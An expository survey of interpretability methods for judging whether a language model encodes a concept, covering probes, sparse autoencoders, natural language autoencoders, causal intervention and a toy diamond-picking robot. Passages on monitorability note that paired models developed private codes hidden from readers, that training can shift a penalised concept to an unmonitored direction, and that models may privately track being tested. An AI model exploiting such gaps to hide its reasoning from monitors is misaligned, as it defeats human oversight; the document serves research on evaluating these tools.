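# Criteria for adequately understanding how a model encodes a concept

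## What it means for a model to encode a concept

A neural network encodes a concept when some part of its internal state stands for that concept, much as lines on a map stand for streets. Researchers in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have claimed that language models encode, among other things, the sentiment of a film review, the part of speech of a word, and the truth of a statement. Engineers hope to use such encodings, for example, to detect a lie, suppress a bias, or define a system's goal in terms of a concept it has already learned.

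Researchers disagree about what it takes to understand how a network encodes a concept. Some are satisfied if a simple classifier can detect the concept from the network's internal numbers. Others want evidence that changing those numbers changes the network's behaviour, or an account of how the rest of the network uses them. Each of these is a proposed standard for understanding the encoding, and a finding can meet one but not another.

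### Activations, directions and the tools for studying them

A network consists of a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new one, using weights set during training. The list a layer computes for one input is the activation at that layer. In a large language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of a text, an activation contains thousands of numbers. It helps to picture the activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

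*The Story So Far*, a blog survey of interpretability, recounts that researchers first looked for concepts in single neurons (single entries of the list) but soon gave up, because networks spread each concept over many neurons and use each neuron for many concepts. Much later work has looked for directions instead. A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations that somebody proposes as the representation of a concept. The survey's example is a network with only three neurons, whose activation averages (0.8, 0, 0.35) over many texts about cats. The arrow from zero to that point is a candidate for the cat direction. To score a new activation against it, one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so (1, 0.2, 0.4) scores 0.94 and (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores 0.08. The candidate may still be poor, because the texts may have covered cats as pets but left out cats in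 biology, which the network may represent with a different direction.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a concept from a model's activations. They run a few thousand labelled texts through the network, record the activation vector for each, and fit one weight per entry of the vector so that the weighted sum separates, say, positive reviews from negative ones. They then test the probe on held-out texts. The weights of this linear probe form a direction in activation space.

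Probes need labels, so they can only find concepts that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train without labels. It converts each activation into a much longer list, nearly all of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds the original activation from that list. Every entry of the long list has its own direction, the full set of directions makes up a dictionary, and the rebuilt activation is a sum of the few directions whose entries are active. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the training objective as the average over the data of

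‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖² + λ‖φ(a)‖₁

where a is the activation, φ the step that produces the long list and ψ the step that rebuilds the activation. The left-hand term penalises rebuilding error. The right-hand term penalises the total size of the active entries and so pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the price of one against the other. The hope is that each dictionary direction will turn out to carry a single concept, which people then name by looking at the texts that activate it. Nothing in the objective mentions concepts, though.

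Unlike both of these tools, ablation and steering change the network's computation. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on another input, and then lets the remaining layers run as usual. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation, so that h becomes h + αv, where v is the direction and α the strength. For example, adding the cat direction while a model writes about furniture might bring cats into the text.

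The word "feature" causes more trouble than any of these. Joshi and colleagues find that interpretability researchers use it for a single neuron, a direction, an entry in an SAE's dictionary, and a node in a circuit, meaning a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour. Elsewhere it means a property of the input, such as fur or a floppy ear. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post by a philosopher, traces the confusion to two sides of one relation, which it names using terms from the philosophy of cognitive science. The vehicle is the thing inside the network that does the encoding, and the content is the thing in the world that the vehicle stands for. Whether a vision model encodes dogs or merely fluffy things is a question about content, while which layer or direction is responsible is a question about the vehicle. A researcher can be right about the vehicle and wrong about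 the content, which is the most dangerous combination for anyone who plans to use the encoding.

### When an internal state counts as a representation

Yetman (2025) notes in *Representation in large language models* that machine learning practitioners apply the word "representation" to practically any state that lies causally between a network's input and its output. By that definition, every activation represents something, so we learn almost nothing from the claim that a model represents honesty. Philosophers of cognitive science use a stricter definition because they use representations to explain why a system succeeds or fails at a task.

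Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, brings their conditions over to language models. The setting is a system cut in two at some layer. An upstream part turns an input s into an activation h(s), and a downstream part turns h(s) into an output. The system performs a task D, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. Z is a property of the inputs, for example whether a word is a noun or a verb, and h(D) is the whole pattern of activations over the task's inputs. Harding suggests that h(D) represents Z if three criteria hold:

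- Information: h(D) bears information about Z.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform D.
- Misrepresentation: h(s) could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z for some input s in D.

The criterion of misrepresentation requires that a model's internal state can be wrong about what it represents. Harding motivates it with an imagined case in which BERT, a language model from 2018, judges whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if the model has an internal state whose function is to register parts of speech and which can get one wrong. Harding then turns the criteria of use and misrepresentation into experiments that alter activations with the help of probes. Harding regards the criteria as building blocks for a theory rather than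 necessary and sufficient conditions, because different theories of representation will adapt them differently.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguishes four aspects of an internal state. The state may carry information, meaning that it depends statistically on something in the world. That information may be useful, depending on the system's goals. For example, the texture of a maze's walls is of no use to a rat looking for cheese, but becomes useful once the rat wants to climb out. The information may also be usable, meaning that its format would let downstream parts of the system extract it. Finally, the system may actually use the information, so that the state has a causal effect downstream. Information can be useful without being in a usable format. The signal leaving the retina, for instance,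 carries useful information about which objects are in view, but in a form so tangled that the brain needs several further stages to extract it. Researchers often treat information as usable if a linear probe can find it, but this is a guess about what the downstream system can do.

The same review explains why information alone cannot account for misrepresentation. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaching the eyes will reach left for an object on the right. Intuitively, the wearer's visual system misrepresents where the object is, yet the statistical dependence between the scene and the internal state is just as strong as in someone without the glasses. A similar problem arises for a brain area that responds both to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. Judged by information alone, the area correctly represents "a face or a face-like outlet" and never makes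 a mistake. Its response to an outlet counts as an error only if we assume that the response has a purpose, such as recognising other people.

Yetman's account is similar to Harding's but differs in emphasis. It gives four conditions that together suffice for an internal state R to represent a feature z: R carries information about z, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, and R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in the circumstances do not disrupt it. Yetman does not require the behaviour to succeed, because someone who holds a map of Toronto upside down still has a map and will get lost systematically. The causal condition keeps the account from counting everything as a representation. A map of Toronto also carries information about the printer's ink stock, but its owner's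 navigation does not depend on that information.

Baker and colleagues don't choose a single definition and hold that different research projects can reasonably use different ones, which seems right for research in general. Still, all three works distinguish between information being present in a model and the model using it, and a probe by itself can show only that the information is present.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

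The difference between presence and use is an instance of a more general distinction in the theory of causation. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into a ladder with three rungs: association (does A go together with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (in this particular case, would B have been different if A had been different?). Evidence on one rung is not enough to support a claim on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to interpretability, and the sentiment of a text is a convenient example.

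A linear probe shows association if, for example, it classifies the sentiment of unseen texts from layer 12 activations with 92% accuracy (an invented figure). This result supports the claim that sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12, but not that layer 12 computes sentiment or that the model represents it there, because the activations may contain the information without the model's computation depending on it.

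Their examples for the higher rungs concern other behaviours, but they also apply here. For an intervention, a researcher takes a set of positive reviews, replaces the part of each activation along the probe's direction with its typical value on negative reviews, and counts how often the model's verdict changes. In Pearl's notation, this compares p(y | do(h := h′)), the distribution of outputs y after the researcher sets the activation to h′, with the ordinary distribution p(y). A difference shows that changing this component changes the verdict on reviews like those tested. It does not show whether the model has other ways of reaching the same verdict, or whether the effect would appear with tweets or legal letters.

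The counterfactual question is whether the model, having called a particular review positive, would have called that same review negative if the sentiment component had been different. Pearl's method for answering it has three steps. Abduction infers the background factors that produced the observed run, action changes the one variable, and prediction works out the new result with the background factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that the usual experiments on activations carry out only the action step, because nobody has a causal model that specifies what to hold fixed.

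A network without randomness has no hidden background factors, so an experimenter can find the counterfactual output for a change to one number by rerunning the same review with the same weights and that number altered. To claim that this output shows what would happen if only the review's sentiment, as the model encodes it, were different, the experimenter must also show that the number represents sentiment and nothing else. If sentiment and topic always varied together in the data, the edit may have changed both.

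Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. They assigned one rung to each claim's method and one to its wording, and found that roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supports. This figure is rough because a language model made the first round of annotations under human oversight, the papers were not a formal sample, and the scoring treats ordinary verbs such as "encodes" as causal claims. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to an immature vocabulary, not to unreliable findings. But a reader cannot tell from the sentence "the model encodes sentiment" which kind of evidence supports it.

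### Goal engineering

Goal engineering means setting or changing what a system pursues by acting on its internal encoding of a concept. On this idea, once a system has learned what a diamond is, the hard part is done, and the engineer only has to connect the system's choices to that encoding. The term has no settled meaning, and two other uses of it don't involve activations. Greyling, in *Goal Engineering*, uses it for giving a coding agent one bounded objective with a test for when the work is done, as xAI's Grok Build has allowed since June 2026. Grammarly, the writing-software company, uses it for the skill of defining outcomes and delegating them to AI agents.

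Closely related ideas go by other names, including "Retarget the Search" and *Goals selected from learned knowledge*. *Goals selected from learned knowledge* lists steering as a possible approach but does not favour it, because adding a direction to a language model's activations does not select a goal in the full sense. The model has no separate subsystem that uses an explicit representation of a goal to direct its behaviour. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has a related programme called *Intentional design*, which aims to use knowledge of a model's internals to shape its training.

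The choice of standard matters more here than for most uses of interpretability. Suppose researchers looking for the encoding of "diamond" instead find the encoding of a correlate, a different property that accompanies diamonds in all the data tested. A monitoring tool built on the correlate will be wrong whenever one occurs without the other, which may be rare. But a robot whose goal is the correlate will seek it out. If the correlate is glitter, and broken glass is easier to find than diamonds, the robot will mostly collect glass, a mistake that never occurred in the data. The system's choices must also depend on the encoding, or intervening on it will accomplish nothing. The encoding may also move after researchers find it. *The Story So Far* describes engineers penalising a network during training for using a particular cat direction while still rewarding it for tasks on which thinking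 about cats helps. Training then tends to move the concept to a direction that the penalty does not cover.

### Five standards

Five standards recur in claims to understand how a network encodes a concept.

- Reconstruction: the proposed encoding, usually an SAE's dictionary, suffices to rebuild the activations with little error.
- Prediction: someone who knows the value of the encoding can predict what the model will do.
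- Intervention: removing the encoding removes the behaviour that depends on the concept (necessity), and setting the encoding produces that behaviour (sufficiency). A stricter version, causal abstraction, requires interventions on the network to match interventions on a simpler causal model under a fixed translation between the two.
- Generalisation: the finding also holds off distribution, that is, on inputs of a kind absent from the data that researchers used to find or test the encoding.
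- Downstream use: someone can explain what later parts of the network compute from the encoding.

Reconstruction and prediction require only evidence of association, the lowest rung of Pearl's causal ladder, while intervention belongs on the middle rung. One can add generalisation to any of the other standards, since a probe, a dictionary or a steering direction may fail on new inputs. Downstream use is closest to Harding and Yetman's criteria for a representation, but they ask whether the system uses the information, while this standard requires an explanation of how the system uses it.

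### The diamond robot

Nobody knows in advance how a large language model encodes a concept, so it is hard to tell whether a standard has led a researcher to the wrong conclusion. A toy case avoids this problem. A robot looks at objects one at a time, and for each object one of its layers computes five numbers, d, g, u, w and b. One object in ten is a diamond. In the data, all diamonds glitter and nothing else does. The robot picks up an object when d + 2w exceeds 0.5.

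| Entry | Value for a diamond | Value for any other object | Variance in the data | Weight in the pick-up rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 1 |
| g (glitter) | 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| u | 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| w | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| b (scene brightness) | varies | varies | 100 | 0 |

The variance is 0.09 because the quantity equals 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise, and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Brightness is independent of what the object is and varies more than a thousand times as much. On the data, d + 2w equals 1 for every diamond and 0 for every other object, so the robot picks up all the diamonds and leaves everything else.

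Yetman measures information as mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another: I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H is entropy. If one object in ten is a diamond, whether an object is a diamond has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. Knowing any one of d, g or u removes all of that uncertainty, while knowing w or b removes none. In the terms of Baker and colleagues, d, g and u all carry the information, the information is useful for collecting diamonds, and its format is highly usable. But the robot uses only d. A probe trained on g or u would classify every object in the data correctly while reading a number that has no influence on what the robot does. Conversely, the entry w is inactive on all the data but has twice the weight of d in the rule.

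The table does not show whether d tracks diamonds or glitter. Every diamond in the data glitters and no piece of glass does, so both hypotheses fit equally well.

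## Rebuilding the activations with little error

Reconstruction is the easiest of the five standards to apply, because it requires no labels and no decision about which concept to look for. A researcher records a network's activations, converts them into the proposed encoding, rebuilds them from that encoding and measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals. Most work of this kind uses sparse autoencoders, but a newer method, which the AI company Anthropic published in May 2026, uses English text as the encoding.

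### Measuring the error

SAE training balances the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², where x is the activation and x̂ the rebuilt version, against the sparsity penalty. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses 32 dictionary directions for every entry of the activation. A dictionary of that size could rebuild the same activation exactly in infinitely many ways, and the sparsity penalty selects among them. Some newer SAEs cap the number of active directions instead of using a penalty.

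Squared error depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

E stands for the average over the data. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 0 means the reconstruction does no better than always guessing the average activation.

A related measure is how much the network's loss increases when the researcher replaces x with its reconstruction x̂ and runs the remaining layers. For a language model, the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next word. This intervention tests the reconstruction as a whole, not any particular concept in it.

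A high FVE shows that the encoding leaves out little of the activation. This matters because the part left out could contain a concept, and it is not just noise. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the SAE's error vector and over 90% of its size. It also found that larger SAEs mostly struggle with the same contexts as smaller ones. If errors recur in the same contexts, an SAE could miss the same concept every time.

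An SAE can rebuild the activations with little error and still lose the concept, because the error is measured as a share of the total variance, and most of that variance may have nothing to do with the concept. The diamond robot's five entries have a total variance of 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0 + 100 = 100.27. Suppose an SAE rebuilds the brightness b perfectly and replaces d, g and u with their averages. It explains 100/100.27, or 99.7%, of the variance, but loses everything that distinguishes a diamond from a stone.

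The loss measure would catch this mistake. With d fixed at its average of 0.1, the sum d + 2w never reaches 0.5, so the robot never picks anything up. But it still acts correctly on the nine objects out of ten that are not diamonds. A language model's loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a concept that matters in one sentence out of a million could disappear from the reconstruction with almost no effect on the loss.

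Perfect reconstruction would not solve the problem either. Since d, g and u always rise together, a single dictionary direction that points equally along all three can rebuild them without error. If every direction has length one, this merged direction needs an entry of √3, about 1.73, for each diamond, while three separate directions need three entries of 1. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower for the merged direction. A researcher would find one entry that is active on exactly the diamonds, but would not learn from it that the robot uses d and ignores g and u. The entry w, which has the largest weight in the pick-up rule, would get no direction because it is always zero in the data.

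### High scores from the wrong dictionary

The correct directions in a real network aren't known, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from directions they chose. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them in varying amounts. They then trained four types of SAE, matching the data by giving each a dictionary of 3,200 directions and about 20 active entries per activation.

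In one version of the experiment, some directions occurred far more often than others, as happens in practice. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. One of them, called TopK, recovered 43% of the true directions, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. This bias is a problem for anyone looking for a rare concept. In another version, all directions were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three recovered almost none (one found 3 out of 3,200) despite explaining roughly 67% of the variance. The failure is therefore avoidable, but it could not be detected from the reconstruction score.

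The artificial directions occurred independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text. Korznikov and colleagues expect more realistic data to make recovery harder. They also note that mathematicians who study sparse dictionaries have long known that a dictionary can reconstruct data well without recovering the true directions.

Another way to test a measure is to apply it to a model that has learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights, whose activations still reflect patterns in the text they receive. The usual measures of SAE quality were broadly similar for random and trained models, which suggests that an SAE may partly describe the text rather than what the model has learned about it.

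Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. They used activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and a JumpReLU SAE with about 160 active entries. The ordinary SAE explained 85% of the variance. When they fixed the dictionary directions at random values and trained the rest, the SAE explained 58%. When they instead fixed the encoder, the part that decides which entries are active, at random values, it explained 60%. It explained 79% when they let each dictionary direction move during training but required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

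The 79% baseline is less random than it sounds, although Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how close it comes to 85%. A direction of length one with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, which leaves plenty of room for learning. The frozen versions are a cleaner control, and they score at least 25 percentage points below the ordinary SAE, so learning the directions helps. Still, random directions explain more than half of the variance, so a score of 0.6 is weak evidence that a dictionary has found anything. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a case against using them.

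The design of an SAE also restricts which concepts it can find. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, analyse the step that sets most entries to zero. They show that in common designs this step replaces a list of numbers v with the nearest list in some permitted set S:

Π_S(v) = argmin over π in S of ‖π − v‖²

In the oldest design, the ReLU SAE, S contains every list without negative numbers. TopK also limits each list to k non-zero entries. Each choice of S is an assumption about the data. An entry in a ReLU SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. No such boundary exists if the activations for other concepts surround the activations for that one. TopK allows at most k active entries for every input, which is too few for a concept that takes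 up more than k dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues confirmed both problems on artificial clusters of points, and found similar ones in a small language model and a vision model. They propose a design called SpaDE, which measures how far an activation is from learned reference points and lets the number of active entries vary. SpaDE found concepts that the other designs missed, but Hindupur and colleagues doubt that any single design is best for all data. A researcher who finds no entry for diamonds therefore can't conclude that the network doesn't encode diamonds.

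### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the dictionary with text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Chalnev independently developed a similar method. People can read the encoding without first working out what each of thousands of dictionary entries means.

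An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, turns an activation h into a written explanation z. It receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with h inserted at a point where the numbers for a word would normally go, and writes a few short paragraphs. The second, the activation reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the explanation without seeing h, and a learned linear map plus a constant turns its own activation at the last word into a reconstruction of h. Training minimises the average of

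‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstruction and every h is first scaled to length one.

Copies of the model can't rebuild the activations without further training, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word and produces nonsense. Training therefore begins with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be representing internally at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

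The two models then train together. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write explanations from which the reconstructor recovers h with little error, and the reconstructor learns from the same explanations by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it had after the warm start. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

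A low reconstruction error doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. With the warm start, the explanations stayed readable. *Natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic's plain-language introduction to the method, emphasises that they also became more informative over training. The paper supports this with five tests in which the researchers could anticipate what the activation should contain. Scores on these tests improved, though sometimes only slightly, such as from 83% to 86% on a classification task.

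To check whether an explanation concerns something the model uses, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited explanations and steered the model with the result. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", which it normally did by ending the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and subtracted the original reconstruction from the edited one. They added the difference Δ to the model's activation at the line break:

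h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

With a large enough α, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers estimate that the edit worked about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When they replaced the whole activation with the edited reconstruction, Opus 4.6's behaviour didn't change. The same replacement reliably produced "mouse" in an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, when they used an NLA at the layer where earlier work had located the rhyme plan. The researchers suggest that in Opus 4.6 the plan may matter more at another layer or be spread over several words, or that the reconstruction may be too inaccurate.

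The result of the mouse experiment could simply mean that steering with text about mice makes a model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 had to name an odd number, but its system prompt contained code that rewarded even ones, and it almost always named an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered with the difference. This increased the share of odd answers more than steering with a random vector did, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

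### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to recover the activation. They imagine an explanation whose first clause lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and whose second clause interprets the state as the model's choice to break bad news gently. The word list identifies the state and may already be enough to reconstruct the activation, while the second clause describes what the state does. Deleting the second clause, or replacing it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as it moved the reconstructed vector. A false clause could therefore score as well as a true one if the reconstructed vector were equally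 close to the original.

One could object that words about what a state does can matter, since changing "reward" to "penalty" changed both the reconstruction and the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but reply that the edited word picks out a different region of activation space. Whether the state in that region does what the word suggests is a separate question, which the researchers answered by steering the model, not from the reconstruction score. Šekrst and Geld add that the steering experiment doesn't show whether the state is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards certain outputs, because all three would respond in the same way.

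The argument shows that a high score can coexist with false claims, but not how often this happens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already looked into that question by deleting single claims from explanations. Deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, so the score does track truth to some extent. But the effect was noisy, and false claims related to the text mattered more to the reconstruction than unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text's topic, and that true claims do better because they are usually closest.

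In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested this more strictly on a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. He first checked whether the reconstructor came closer to the true activation when given that activation's explanation than when given an explanation of another activation. It did in all 320 comparisons. He then compared the correct explanation with copies in which another language model had made one claim false, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The correct explanation gave the closer reconstruction only 60.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 47% to 73% that includes chance.

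A false claim in the explanation increased the angle between the reconstruction and the true activation by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. Swapping in the explanation of a different activation added almost 24 degrees. The experiment covers one NLA, and its single-claim comparison uses only 35 conversations. It tests only claims about the conversation, such as its topic, and not claims about the model's own thinking, which are what people would most want from an NLA.

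*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found a similar gap in another NLA, for a Qwen2.5-7B model. Its reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when Dingeto replaced specific claims with false ones, one at a time, the reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound on the share of claims that matter, because the test often misses such claims. The score stayed high when Dingeto paraphrased the text but collapsed when he masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the gist of the text.

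Dingeto also saw the verbalizer and reconstructor develop private codes in small artificial models. False wording carried information that only the reconstructor trained with that verbalizer could use. Larger NLAs show little sign of this so far. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing explanations or translating them into French barely reduced the FVE, and Denamganaï also found that rewording by an outside model usually did little damage.

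*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B whose warm start used guesses from Claude that were related to each text but deliberately untrue. After the warm start, its FVE was 0.33, compared with 0.61 for a normally trained NLA. By the end of reinforcement learning, it had reached 0.68, close to the normal NLA's 0.70, even though a language model judged 99.3% of its claims implausible. Training didn't make the normal NLA more truthful either, as the share of its claims judged plausible fell from 21% to 7.6%.

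One likely reason is that even the false explanations usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA with a warm start on only the final paragraph of each guess, the one about the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. Training for reconstruction did remove useless text. When the experimenters added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to every guess, it disappeared within 100 steps. These were small NLAs with little training data, and Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 is much more accurate. According to the same post, 64% of its claims about themes are plausible, but only 24% of its claims about details. Its FVE is 0.61, lower than that of either small NLA, even though it is the most truthful of the three.

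### Checking explanations by other methods

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat a good reconstruction as proof that an explanation is true. They advise reading explanations for their themes, trusting claims more when they recur over several neighbouring words, and using NLAs mainly to generate hypotheses that other methods can test.

In one case study, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian long before the reply began, as if the model took the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples that paired a translated English prompt with an untranslated reply. In another case, Opus 4.6 ignored a rigged calculator's answer of 492 and reported the correct 491. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance, and attribution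 graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this. In both cases the persuasive evidence came from outside the NLA, although the researchers used its explanations to decide where to look.

This procedure is harder to follow when nobody can observe the thing in question, such as a model's private belief that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that ought to affect such a belief. They compared tests with real use, steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested, and rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. How often the NLA's explanations mentioned testing changed mostly as expected. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but object that a state encoding artificial wording or benchmark format would pass the same checks.

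Šekrst and Geld propose that NLAs report identifying claims separately from characterising claims, and mark the characterising claims as hypotheses until someone has tested them by changing the model's internal state. The rabbit experiment already provides a way to do this. A researcher edits one characterising clause and reconstructs the activations from both versions of the text. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score never supported the clause. If it changes, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether the model behaves as the clause predicts.

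## Predicting what the model will do

A claim about how a model encodes a concept is more credible if it lets someone say in advance what the model will do. But researchers use "prediction" to mean at least three different things, and each needs its own test.

| Starting point | What someone predicts | A measure |
|---|---|---|
| An English description of a direction | Which texts activate the direction | AUROC, or the correlation between guessed and true activations |
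| A readout, meaning the concept's value as computed from the activation | The model's output | Balanced accuracy or AUROC |
| An account of how the encoding affects the output | The effect of an intervention that nobody has run yet | The gap between the predicted and the observed change |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on positive examples and the accuracy on negative ones.

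### Descriptions and activations

People label each direction in an SAE's dictionary with a short description, such as "mentions of gemstones". An accurate description should let a reader predict which texts will activate the direction. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes two main ways of testing this. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 simulate a direction by guessing from its description how strongly each word of a text would activate it. The description scored well if the guesses correlated with the true values. In 2024, the research group EleutherAI used open models and asked them only whether a text activates the direction, which cut the cost by a factor of about 150.

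*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a detailed version of this test. One language model writes a one-sentence description of a direction from a sample of texts. Another receives the description and a short excerpt, and answers yes or no to whether the direction is active. The paper computes the AUROC from the log odds of "yes", using up to 50 excerpts that activate each direction and 50 random ones that don't. A harder version replaces the random excerpts with ones that activate a similar direction. If a direction responds only to diamonds but its description is "mentions of gemstones", the description will do well against random excerpts about tax law or football, but an excerpt about rubies will expose the mistake.

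The design of a test can affect the score more than the description does. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined a variant called fuzzing, in which the scorer sees a text with some words marked and judges whether those words activate the direction. On 500 directions from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, language models that read the descriptions had a balanced accuracy of 0.838. A rule that ignored the descriptions reached 0.979 by exploiting the pattern of the marks. The paper also ran simulations on natural text cut at random points, which removes one such shortcut because the strongest activation is no longer always at the centre of the excerpt. Guesses based on the real descriptions had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations, compared with 0.013 for shuffled descriptions. The descriptions therefore carry some information, but a correlation of 0.33 corresponds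 to only about 11% of the variance.

Even a perfect score would show only that the description fits the inputs that activate a direction. *SAEExplainer* (2026) therefore also gives every description an output score. The researchers steer the model with the direction and with random control directions, then ask a judge model which of three sets of texts fits the description. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) uses a similar measure that compares text written under steering with text written under ablation.

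### Readouts and outputs

In the diamond robot, g and u predict every pick-up perfectly, although the robot uses neither. Because g, u and d have the same value for every object in this data, no measure of how well a readout predicts the output can distinguish them.

Accuracy can also make a poor readout look good. Only one object in ten is a diamond, so someone who always answers "no" is right on about 90% of pick-ups without looking at the robot. A readout that caught half the diamonds and raised no false alarms would be right 95% of the time, only five points better. Balanced accuracy shows the difference more clearly: always answering "no" scores 50%, and catching half the diamonds scores 75%.

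A probe has a further way to get a high score without finding the concept, which is to memorise. Imagine a probe for parts of speech. If its training data contain "dog" many times, always as a noun, the probe can learn to recognise the word "dog" and store the answer. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to detect this. They give every word type a random label, so that "dog" might always count as a verb and "quickly" always as a noun, and train a second probe to predict these labels from the same activations. The random labels have no linguistic meaning, so the second probe can do well only by memorising which word got which label. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

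selectivity = score on the real task − score on the control task

If a probe scores 95% on parts of speech and 85% on random labels (invented figures), its selectivity is only 10 points, and most of its accuracy could come from memorizing the labels.

In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) applied this correction to 12 linguistic properties at 19 points during the training of two small language models. They also measured how strongly the gradients of the next-word loss concentrated along the probe's directions, again compared with a control task. For parts of speech, this concentration peaked early in training and then declined, whereas probe performance usually keeps rising. A probe's score therefore doesn't track how sensitive the model's predictions are to the probe's directions.

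A control task would not expose g either. A probe that reads a single 0 or 1 can't memorise random labels for thousands of objects, so its selectivity would be high. Control tasks show that the probe didn't supply the answer itself, but not that the network uses the information.

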